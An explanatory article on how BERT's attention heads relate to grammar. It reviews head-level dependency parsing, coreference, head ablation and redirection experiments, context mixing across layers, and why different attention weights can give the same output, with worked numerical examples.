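Dependency grammar links each word in a sentence to its governor, the word it modifies or completes. In the example, "loaf" is the direct object of "burned", and the second "the" is the determiner of "loaf". Clark and colleagues took *Wall Street Journal* sentences already annotated with these links and treated each attention head as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. They counted how often the prediction was right for each grammatical relation, testing both directions (dependent to governor and governor to dependent). For the roughly 8% of words that consist of several tokens, they summed the weights going to the tokens and averaged the weights coming from them.

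Some relations are easy to guess from position alone, so "What Does BERT Look At?" compares each head with the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, that rule picks the word two to the left of the object as its verb. This works for "burned the loaf" but fails for "burned the last loaf".

| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
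| Determiner ("the" in "the loaf") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was burned") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("bread oven") | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Head 8-10 beats the fixed offset by nearly 47 points, so it must be responding to more than distance. Head 4-10 does no better on noun compounds than a rule that always picks the next word to the right. No single head comes close to parsing whole sentences.

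The 86.8% score doesn't show that head 8-10 can tell direct objects from other nouns, because the test covers only words that are direct objects. In "The chef burned the loaf on Monday", a head that linked every noun to the nearest verb on its left would link both "loaf" and "Monday" to "burned", but only "loaf" would count towards the score. This rule would also have been a harder baseline to beat than a fixed offset.

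The score also depends on how the head ranks the words, not on how much weight they get. A head could put 95% of its weight on [SEP] and 3% on the verb and still count as correct. But Clark and colleagues note that including the special tokens makes little difference to most heads' accuracy.

### Coreference

Head 5-4 seems to link expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the company" and a later "it", a relation called coreference. Clark and colleagues tested this on texts in which annotators had marked such expressions. They checked whether the main word of each expression attends most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. Head 5-4 was right 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other expression was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A rule-based system that also checks number, gender and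 person reached 69%.

This is a good result for a single head, especially since the other methods choose only among the marked expressions while the head chooses among all the words. For noun phrases other than names and pronouns, the head scored 58%, against 40% for matching the main word. Word matching therefore can't explain all of the head's success, and Clark and colleagues suggest it can also match synonyms.

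### The best of many heads

Each accuracy in the table belongs to the best of 144 heads, and Clark and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose it. Choosing the best head and reporting its accuracy on the same data biases that accuracy upward. For example, suppose all 288 candidates (144 heads in two directions) had a true accuracy of 50%, and each was independently tested on 1,000 words. The standard error would be 1.6 points, and the best candidate would score about 54.5% by chance. Inflation of this size could easily produce the 0.2-point lead on noun compounds, but not the lead of head 8-10.

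Besides luck in sampling, there is a risk that one of so many heads matches a grammatical relation consistently but by accident. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the 384 heads of BERT-large, using different texts and ignoring the direction of the link. As a useful control for accidental matches, they repeated the test on a BERT-large with random weights. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also found object heads in the encoders of English-to-Russian translation models.

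| Model | Best head for direct objects | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| BERT-large, uncased | 86.4% | 40.5% |
| BERT-large, cased | 77.4% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.3% | 40.5% |
| Translation encoder, news data | 78% | 41% |
| Translation encoder, film subtitles | 84% | 46% |
| BERT-large, random weights | 12.9% | 40.5% |

The texts and scoring rules differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But a pattern that reappears in six separately trained models is very unlikely to be an accident of one search. The control is imperfect because random heads lack the variety of regular patterns that trained heads have.

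Htut and colleagues report that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI raised the best score for clausal subjects, a rare relation (as in "What she said surprised him"), from 48.1% to 63.0%. All the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained only 27 cases. If so, the improvement is four more correct answers, and the best random head got six right.

### Combining the heads

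If each head specialises in a few relations, a combination of heads should parse much better than any one of them. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small model trained to read grammatical links from BERT's attention maps while BERT itself stays fixed. The probability that word i is the governor of word j is

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ))

where αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k. The probe learns two numbers for each head, wₖ and uₖ, or 288 in total. It attached 61% of words to the right governor.

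A second version of the probe also receives GloVe vectors, which represent each word's meaning independently of context, and uses them to decide how much to rely on each head. For "the" and "cat", for example, it can rely on head 8-11, which is good at determiners. This version reached 77%. A network with the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention maps, reached 58%, so the maps add 19 points. The probe reached only 30% with maps from a BERT whose layers had random weights.

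The attention maps therefore contain a lot of information about grammar. But BERT's later layers can't use them as the probe does, because a head passes on only its output vector, not its attention weights. The probe could use a link to "burned" even if head 8-10 copied almost nothing from that word.

### Disabling heads in fine-tuned models

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link a word like "sell" to the participants in the event, such as the buyer and the goods. They used 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database annotated with these semantic roles. They chose sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, so that a head couldn't succeed just by attending to a neighbour. Two heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on the linked words. When they disabled either head by making its weights uniform, accuracy didn't fall on any of the GLUE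 tasks.

Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. This is plausible for these tasks, but the evidence that the two heads track semantic roles is weak. Part of that evidence is that their weights are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but one or two of any 144 heads will always be in the top 1%.

They also disabled each of the other heads, one at a time. On each task, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC, and disabling all of layer 1 raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. These gains are again the best of many attempts, and the tests are small. The RTE validation set has 277 examples, so 3.2 points is about nine answers. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points. It is safer to conclude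 that BERT can do these tasks without the learned weights of most individual heads than that the heads were harming it.

Setting a head's output to zero gives similar results. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with an uncased BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and found that removing a single head usually had little effect on accuracy. They then removed all but the best of the twelve heads in each layer in turn. The largest loss was 0.96 points, in layer 9, followed by 0.72 in layer 8, and none of the twelve changes was statistically significant. The result also held when they chose the remaining head on separate data.

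We can't learn much about head 8-10 from this, because a model can often do the GLUE tasks without knowing which noun is the object of which verb.

### Why removing one head can miss its contribution

Other heads can compensate for a missing one. Suppose BERT has to choose between two words, and two heads each add 3 to the log odds of the right one, which would otherwise be −1.

| Heads working | Log odds | Probability of the right word | Answer |
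|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 99% | Right |
| Either one | 2 | 88% | Right |
| Neither | −1 | 27% | Wrong |

Removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that counts right answers would show no effect for either. A test that measures probabilities would at least show a drop from 99% to 88%.

Michel and colleagues' results suggest that BERT has this kind of redundancy. When they removed heads from the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important, accuracy dropped sharply once about 40% were gone. If the effects of removing heads added up, cutting all twelve layers to one head each would lower accuracy by only about 3.3 points, the sum of the changes from cutting each layer separately. The comparison is rough because the two experiments didn't keep the same heads, but the layers seem able to compensate for one another only while most of them are intact.

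To rank the heads, Michel and colleagues estimated how sensitive the loss L is to switching each head off:

Iₕ = E |yₕ · ∂L/∂yₕ|

Here yₕ is the output of head h, and E is the average over many examples. The absolute value prevents positive and negative effects in different examples from cancelling. But this score also measures each head while all the others are working, so two interchangeable heads can both appear unimportant.

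Voita and colleagues kept training the model as they removed heads, so that it could adapt. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and penalized the number of open gates, so that training closed the gates on the heads the model needed least. They kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the lost heads. With 10 of 48 heads left, translation quality was only 0.15 BLEU points lower on news data, and with 4 heads left it was 0.25 points lower on subtitles. Heads that track grammar or neighbouring words were removed last. When few heads remained, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

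This is better evidence that grammar heads are useful than any accuracy score, because they remained when heads were scarce. It also shows that a function can move to another head, but the move happened during further training, so it doesn't show that another head could already perform the function. Translation into Russian may require more grammar than BERT's tasks, because Russian nouns change form with their role in the sentence.

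*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests one theoretical reason for spare heads. In its simplified attention layer, a model with H heads and F hidden features to detect needs roughly one head per feature, and the other H − F can be removed with little loss. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that using several heads reduces interference between relations, and that this predicts both specialised heads and heads that are safe to remove. Nobody knows how many features BERT has in this sense, so neither account identifies which of its heads are spare.

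### Forcing heads to attend to the wrong noun

A researcher can also redirect a head instead of removing it. If a model uses the head to find a subject, making it attend to another noun should make the model treat that noun as the subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tried this with GPT-2 small, in which earlier work had found four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects.

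They used 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is". The next word could be "amused", which fits the woman, or "dusty", which fits the window. Let P be the probability of the word that fits the subject when the model has only these two choices. Their measure of subject preference is

σ = (P_full − P_distractor) / (P_subject − P_distractor)

P_full comes from the whole opening, P_subject from "The woman is" and P_distractor from "The window is". If these were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, σ would be 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. A value of 1 means the model behaves as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if "window" were.

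Normally, the average σ was 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, the average fell to 0.72. If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, it should have fallen below 0.5.

Forcing any head to attend to "window" brings some information about windows to the verb, so they repeated the change with random sets of four other heads. On the two-word measure, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the resampled comparisons, too many to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a measure that covers every possible next word, the figure was 3.5%, just under their 5% threshold. The subject heads may therefore have some special influence, but the model has other ways to find the subject. For example, the other 140 heads can still bring information about "woman" to the verb.

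The study covers a single construction with "is" or "are", and other models may depend more on one head. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes how Pythia-1b, a decoder with a billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Its circuit consists of feed-forward neurons that process the subject, one attention head in layer 13 that carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and a few more neurons that favour singular or plural forms. Agreement depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and a single head may carry that more easily than everything that makes "amused" a likely next word.

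A grammar head's attention could also be a result of the model's analysis of a sentence rather than a cause of it. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used probes to trace when grammatical structure appears in BERT's hidden vectors. In cases where BERT-base got the verb's agreement right, the subject and verb aligned around layer 5. The best head for subjects, 8-2, is three layers later, so it may attend to the verb because the vectors already reflect the link. The same could be true of head 8-10, although these results concern subjects, not objects.

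Redirecting attention would work in BERT too. In "The chef who burned the loaf sold the cake", a researcher could force head 8-10 to attend from "cake" to "burned" instead of "sold" and see whether BERT's guess for a masked "sold" changes. Other heads in layer 8 could serve as controls.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Experiments on a finished model share a weakness. A head may have been essential while the model was learning and have become dispensable since, or the model may break without it only because other parts have adapted to its presence. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore changed attention while BERT was training. (This is a different Chen from the first author of *SepLLM*.)

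They first trained BERT-base normally from three random starting points and scored its heads with Clark and colleagues' method. The accuracy of the best heads rose abruptly early in training. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but something else could have caused both.

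Among 25 finished BERT models, each trained from a different starting point, those whose heads tracked grammar more accurately did not do better on BLiMP.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser identified as grammatically linked. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises these weights and a negative λ rewards them. Because γ takes the maximum over all heads, moving a link to another head doesn't avoid the penalty. The experiment therefore avoids the compensation problem that affects tests of single heads.

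| Training (100,000 steps, average of three runs) | Loss on masked words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression lowered the BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of their advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical capabilities, which seems too strong for most of what BLiMP measures. They add that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

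Rewarding syntactic attention didn't improve BLiMP scores and made the models much worse at predicting masked words. BERT apparently benefits from some syntactic attention, but this attention competes with other uses of its heads. Suppressing syntactic attention only briefly at the start of training improved the masked-word loss slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

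The penalty may also have suppressed attention to adjacent tokens, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours. In the suppressed models, attention depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of it. Translation encoders lose a lot of accuracy without their neighbour heads, so weaker attention to neighbours could account for part of the drop in BLiMP scores here. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalising attention between words that are just as close but have no grammatical link would show how much of the drop comes from suppressing syntactic attention.

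## Why heads in deeper layers are harder to read

Saying that "loaf" attends to "burned" in head 8-10 describes attention between two positions. The head's input at each position is the hidden vector from layer 7, which already contains information from other words after seven rounds of attention. Treating a weight on position j as attention to word j assumes that the vector there still mainly represents word j.

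In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that much of the early work, including Vig's visualisations and the survey by Clark and colleagues, made this assumption without testing it. The assumption is safe in layer 1, where heads like 1-1 work directly on the input embeddings. It becomes less safe with each layer, as context mixing blends information from many input tokens into each hidden vector.

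To see how much this can matter, suppose a head in a deep layer updates "loaf" in a three-word text, and we know what share of each hidden vector comes from each word. All the values are invented.

| Position | Attention weight from "loaf" | Share from "chef" | Share from "burned" | Share from "loaf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chef | 0.10 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| burned | 0.80 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| loaf | 0.10 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
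| Head's output | | 31% | 30% | 39% |

The last row averages each column using the attention weights. For "chef", this gives 0.10 × 50 + 0.80 × 30 + 0.10 × 20 = 31. The attention map would show a thick line from "loaf" to "burned", yet "burned" contributes least to the output. (The calculation assumes that the transformed vectors are equally long and that the head copies every part of a vector equally well.)

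### How much of a word stays in its vector

Brunner and colleagues developed Hidden Token Attribution to measure the mixing in BERT. If hᵢ is the hidden vector at position i after some layer, and eⱼ is the input embedding of token j, the share of token j in hᵢ is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hᵢ/∂eⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hᵢ/∂eₖ‖

The derivative ∂hᵢ/∂eⱼ is a table of how much each of the 768 numbers in hᵢ changes when each of the 768 numbers in eⱼ changes slightly. The double bars reduce this table to a single number for its overall size. A token's share in its own vector is cᵢᵢ.

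They applied the method to the uncased BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 408 sentence pairs from MRPC with an average length of 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share of a token in its own vector | Tokens that are not the main contributor to their own vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, a token's contribution to its own vector drops most in the first layer. In the last layer, the token typically contributes 10.7% of its vector's content, and the rest comes from other tokens. The token's share is still about six times the 1.7% it would contribute in an even split among 58 tokens, and 70% of tokens remain the largest single contributor to their own vector.

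Most of the added content comes from nearby tokens. Adjacent tokens contribute the most at every depth, although tokens more than ten positions away contribute more in the later layers than in the earlier ones. Nouns, verbs and adjectives retain more of their original content than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. The results on MNLI were very similar. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences averaging 11 tokens, the shares were slightly higher, as we would expect when the total is split among fewer tokens.

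Brunner and colleagues also traced individual words. In a pair of sentences about a pie business that doesn't "fit" a company's growth "strategy", the vector at "fit" draws first on its neighbours, then in later layers on its object, "strategy", and on the other "fit" in the paraphrase. If a verb's vector already contains some of its object, an object that attends to its verb in head 8-10 may partly be getting its own content back, as "loaf" does in the example above.

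### Mixed vectors that still identify their word

A word can make up a small share of a hidden vector and still be easy to recover from it. For each layer, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map, a learned matrix that estimates the input embedding at a position from the hidden vector there. They then found the input embedding in the same text that was closest in angle to the estimate. Token identifiability is the percentage of tokens for which this lookup finds the right embedding. In the last layer it was still 93% on texts not used to train the map, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

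The vectors do change form with depth. When Brunner and colleagues compared hidden vectors directly with input embeddings, without the map, the lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12, but a map trained on layer 12 did even better on the earlier layers than on layer 12 itself.

Heavy mixing is compatible with 93% recovery because the lookup only has to find the best match. Suppose a token contributes 10.7% of its own vector and the 57 other tokens contribute equal shares of the rest, about 1.6% each. If these contributions point in unrelated directions, the vector resembles its own token almost seven times as strongly as any other, even though most of it comes from the other tokens.

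This doesn't explain why many tokens can be identified even when they are not the main contributor to their own vector. Such tokens make up 30% of tokens in the last layer, but the lookup fails for only 7% of all tokens, so at least 23% are identifiable even though another token contributes more. A plausible reason is that a token's own content comes largely through the residual connection, while other tokens' content passes through the heads' value and output matrices, which can change its direction. A linear map can then amplify the token's own content and suppress the rest.

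The lookup is also easier than naming a word, because the candidates are the tokens of one text rather than BERT's whole vocabulary of 30,000. The input embeddings also include position vectors, so a map could find the right token partly by its position. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, citing an earlier finding that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. But some of it probably remains. MRPC pairs are often paraphrases, so many words appear once in each sentence, and only the position and segment vectors distinguish the two copies. For these words, a hidden vector that recorded only the word would lead to the wrong copy about half the time.

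Input text can be recoverable from a hidden vector without being prominent in it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different input texts produce different hidden vectors in transformer language models, and found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof and that the difficulty lies in computing the text efficiently. The proof would hold even if the trace of the input were too faint to affect any prediction.

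The 93% recovery rate is more informative because a linear map achieves it. A head also uses linear maps to produce its queries, keys and values, so a deep head could in principle pick out a word from the blend at its position. But a value keeps only part of a hidden vector. Even if the verb has a small share in the whole vector at "burned", the value that head 8-10 computes there could be mostly about the verb. It could also be mostly about something else, and neither the shares nor the recovery rate shows which.

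### Attention compared with the original words

Pascual and colleagues extended the method from hidden vectors to the outputs of individual heads. Using their 1,800 short MNLI examples, they calculated what share of each head's output comes from each hidden vector that enters it and what share comes from each token of the original input. They then compared both sets of shares with the head's attention weights.

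The weights agreed closely with the shares of the head's own inputs. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, was above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. Pascual and colleagues take this as evidence that Hidden Token Attribution measures the flow of information correctly. However, much of the agreement follows from the arithmetic. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) separates a head's response to a small change into the content it passes on and the change in its attention weights. For a change dxⱼ at a position other than i, this gives

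dyᵢ = αᵢⱼ [dxⱼWⱽWᴼ + (f(xⱼ) − yᵢ) dsᵢⱼ]

where dsᵢⱼ is the resulting change in the score of position j. The factor αᵢⱼ applies to both terms, and the matrices in the first term are the same for every position. Shares based on gradients will therefore resemble the attention weights unless the second term is large. The high correlations suggest that it usually isn't, but they are not independent evidence that the method works.

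The agreement with the original words drops quickly with depth. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. The attention maps of these heads still correctly show how the heads distribute their weights over the positions, but not which words the information originally came from.

The two views also differ on direction. Heads attend mostly to positions before the one they update in the early layers, and mostly to positions after it in the later layers. Pascual and colleagues found the same shift in German and Arabic versions of BERT. The shares of the original words, however, are split much more evenly between the two sides, especially after layer 4. Mixing can explain the difference. If the vector three positions after "loaf" has drawn mainly on the text to its left, a later head that attends to it from "loaf" collects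 information about "loaf" and its neighbours, and perhaps about earlier words.

Early heads favour [CLS], at the start of the text, while deeper ones favour [SEP] and periods, at the ends of segments and sentences. This alone would move the average attention from past to future positions, even if the heads treated ordinary words alike in every layer. It is a simpler explanation than the one Pascual and colleagues suggest, which is that BERT processes language from left to right, as people do. They don't describe leaving these tokens out of their analysis. The left-to-right account also doesn't fit the heads that attend to a neighbouring token, since four of the five next-token heads are in the first three layers and three of the four previous-token heads are in layer 4 or deeper.

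When Pascual and colleagues traced the five classes of attention map back to the original words, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, and the block pattern remained visible only up to layer 4. (They interpret the vertical pattern as [SEP] storing context, which is doubtful.) Up to that layer, tokens apparently draw mostly on their own sentence. In deeper layers, a head that attends only within one sentence can still bring in content from the other, because the first sentence's vectors already contain some of it.

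### How little one attention block mixes

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found much less mixing than these results suggest. They extended their norm-based analysis from single heads to the whole attention block, which consists of a layer's twelve heads, the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows. The output of the block at each position splits exactly into a part from the position's own vector, a part from all other positions, and a fixed vector that they ignore. The context-mixing ratio is

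r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

where the double bars now stand for the length of a vector. The own part includes what the residual connection carries and what the heads copy from the position to itself. The table shows how the average ratio falls as the calculation takes in more of the block.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
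| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The figure is 18.8% for BERT-base, measured on Wikipedia segments, and 16.2% for RoBERTa-base. The average over 25 BERT-base models trained from different starting points was 17.5%. In the original model, the figure for individual tokens ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%.

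Attention weights alone suggest that almost everything comes from context, mainly because they leave out the residual connection, which passes on the previous vector unchanged. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the heads add relatively little to that vector because the heads' value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, by an estimated factor of 0.88 on average in BERT-base, and because much of the attention goes to tokens with short transformed vectors. Layer normalisation reduces the heads' contribution a little more, apparently through its learned scale. If a head contributes little, it is less surprising that evening out its weights or removing it often does little harm.

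The ratio was highest for frequent words, which fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that the representations of determiners and prepositions retain less of the original word. It was also higher for masked tokens in the middle and deep layers, at 19 to 30% compared with 15 to 20% overall. This makes sense because a mask token has no word of its own to preserve and BERT has to fill it in from context.

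Overall, the later blocks mix less than the earlier ones. Deep heads must therefore be hard to read because mixing accumulates over all the layers before them, not because any one layer mixes especially strongly.

### Two measures and one layer

After layer 1, the two methods seem to disagree. Hidden Token Attribution traces about 69% of a typical vector to other tokens, while the context-mixing ratio averages only about a fifth per block. Part of the difference comes from how they combine contributions. Hidden Token Attribution adds their sizes, while the mixing ratio adds the vectors and then measures the length of the sum, so contributions in different directions partly cancel.

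For example, suppose a position keeps a vector of length 1 and receives a vector of length 0.04 from each of 57 other tokens, all in unrelated directions. The 57 lengths add up to 2.28, so the token's own share of the total is 1/3.28, or 30%, and the other tokens' share is 70%. But the sum of the 57 vectors is only about 0.04 × √57 = 0.30 long, which gives a mixing ratio of 0.30/1.30, or 23%. The same layer can therefore look much more mixed by the first measure than by the second.

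Neither measure is wrong. A component that responds to the vector's overall direction would mostly pick up the token's own content, but a component tuned to one neighbour's small contribution could still detect it.

### How small amounts of mixing add up

Even light mixing can accumulate over twelve layers. Suppose every layer keeps 82% of what a position had before and takes the other 18% from elsewhere. The share of the original token after twelve layers is then

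0.82¹² ≈ 0.09

This is only an illustration. It treats a ratio of vector lengths as a share of content and assumes that every layer mixes equally. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which Kobayashi and colleagues did not analyse. These blocks bring in no new words, but they can amplify or suppress what the heads have added.

The result is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured, but probably by coincidence. The illustration gives 82% after one layer and 30% after six, whereas they measured 30.6% and 14.4%. The measured share falls steeply in the first layer and slowly afterwards, rather than at a constant rate.

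The calculation also ignores return paths. Some of the content of "loaf" may move to "burned" in one layer and come back to "loaf" in a later one. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a model's response to its input as a sum over such paths, some direct and others through one or more intermediate positions. The effect of these returns depends on which positions exchange content. If each of 58 positions takes its 18% equally from all the others, returns raise the final share from 9% to about 10%. If two positions exchange content only with each other, each ends up with about half of its own. BERT mixes content mostly between nearby positions, so its returns are probably larger than they would be with equal mixing.

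### What gradients leave out

A gradient describes the response to a very small change in the input. Replacing one word with another is a large change, so the response may be weaker or stronger than the gradient predicts. Pascual and colleagues acknowledge that their method is therefore a first-order approximation.

Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient also ignores the size of the input vector, which makes the method unreliable for [SEP].

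The shares also depend on the length of the text. In the example with 57 small contributions, adding another 57 of the same size would lower the token's own share from 30% to 18%, even though its own contribution stays the same. Shares from texts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

Computation is a further limit, since finding all the derivatives for one hidden vector of BERT-base takes 768 backward passes through the model, one for each number in the vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reduces this to a single pass by measuring how much each input token affects the final vector in one chosen direction, such as the one that favours a particular word. The result is narrower but often more useful, because it leaves out mixing that does not affect the chosen word.

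### Tests of mixing from 2025 and 2026

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) returned to the uncased BERT-base with a method that deals with two of these problems. The method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline vector to the actual one and multiplies by the difference between the two, so it accounts for both large changes and the size of the input. They used it to calculate token-to-token contributions within each layer for 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. They measured the attention and feed-forward steps separately, then checked whether the combined results matched the contributions for the whole layer.

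How well they matched depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step, and the best baseline was the vector of the token that the layer was updating. With that baseline, a token's contribution to itself is zero by definition, so the method does not directly measure how much of itself a token keeps. Suzuki and colleagues had to estimate that in another way.

Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the contributions in one sentence, using a baseline of zero. In the first layer, the contributions to each token came mostly from the token itself and its neighbours. Around the middle layers, the distant phrase "a decline of 19%" contributed to "The firm's drop in net", and in the last layers the contributions were spread over the whole sentence. This resembles the shift towards distant tokens in Brunner and colleagues' results, but Suzuki and colleagues did not measure it over more sentences.

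*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compares each head's outputs at different positions, in a model with twelve heads per layer. In the middle layers, similar outputs occur mostly at nearby positions, while in the last layers they extend over whole sentences. This is consistent with sentence-wide mixing, but it could also occur if a head gives all positions the same small output, for example by attending to a sink.

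Several studies of decoders suggest the original word becomes less prominent in deeper layers. In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates each hidden vector into the token's embedding and a contextual part. The embedding keeps a length of about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two parts point in somewhat opposite directions, which suggests the context partly overwrites the token. If the contextual part is everything the layers have added, it includes what the feed-forward blocks computed from the token itself, so not all of the growth comes from other words.

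*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar result for a model of the same design as the smallest GPT-2. The model's two lowest layers remove the input token from its original direction and store it in another. This agrees well with the recovery experiment on BERT, where a learned map finds tokens that a direct comparison misses, although BERT's vectors stay close to their input embeddings for more layers.

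Large decoders may mix tokens at different layers than BERT does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) argues that they mix tokens broadly in roughly the first fifth of their layers and largely stop when attention sinks form. However, it measures mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which doesn't show how much the heads add to the vectors.

*TIDE* (2026) trains a model that adds information about the original token again in every layer. Removing this addition from layer 1 after training raised perplexity by about 8 to 13%, but removing it from deeper layers mattered only in some cases. The researchers conclude that information about the token lasts for several layers and then needs refreshing. However, training with these additions puts less pressure on the model to preserve the information itself, so an ordinary model may keep it for longer.

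*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) tests models in which the heads in some layers compute their values from the original token embeddings instead of the mixed hidden vectors. This helped in deep layers but not in shallow ones, so deep heads may benefit from information about the original word that is hard to extract from an ordinary hidden vector. With this change, a deep head that attends to position j copies content from word j alone. Other words can still influence where the head attends, because its queries and keys still come from mixed vectors.

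## Different attention weights can give the same output

Even if every hidden vector contained only its own word, an attention map could still mislead readers about a head's output. In the paper where they measured context mixing, Brunner and colleagues also proved that when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT-base), infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. Nobody can therefore work out the head's weights from its output, and the rest of the model would make the same prediction whichever set the head used.

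### An example with one dimension

Suppose a head has only one dimension, so each transformed vector f(x) is a single number, and a text has three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3. Two quite different sets of weights give the same output:

0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.0

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.0

A picture of the first set would show a thick line to the middle token, and one of the second would show thick lines to the other two. The output is the same because 2 is the average of 1 and 3, so moving weight from the middle token to its neighbours in equal shares changes nothing. The middle token's weight could be anything from almost 0 to almost 1 with the same output.

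Not every output leaves this much freedom. An output of 3 is possible only if the third token has all the weight.

### Why long texts allow alternatives

For a text of n tokens, let T be the table whose rows are the transformed vectors f(x₁) to f(xₙ). The head's output at position i is αᵢT, where αᵢ is the list of n weights for that position.

The proof starts with the rank of T, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. Each row has 768 numbers, but the head computes them from a value of only 64 numbers, so

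rank(T) ≤ min(n, 64)

If there are more than 64 rows, some of them must be combinations of others. There are then lists z of n numbers, not all zero, for which zT = 0. These lists make up the null space of T, which has at least n − 64 dimensions. Adding one of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

(αᵢ + z)T = αᵢT

The new weights must also be valid probabilities, so they must sum to 1 and none can be negative. They sum to 1 only if the numbers in z sum to 0. This extra condition leaves at least n − 65 dimensions for z, so alternatives are certain to exist from 66 tokens on. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they stay non-negative if the multiple of z added to them is small enough. In the example, z is 0.2 × (1, −2, 1).

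The attention weights over a 128-token text can change in 127 independent ways without changing their sum. At least 63 of these leave the output unchanged.

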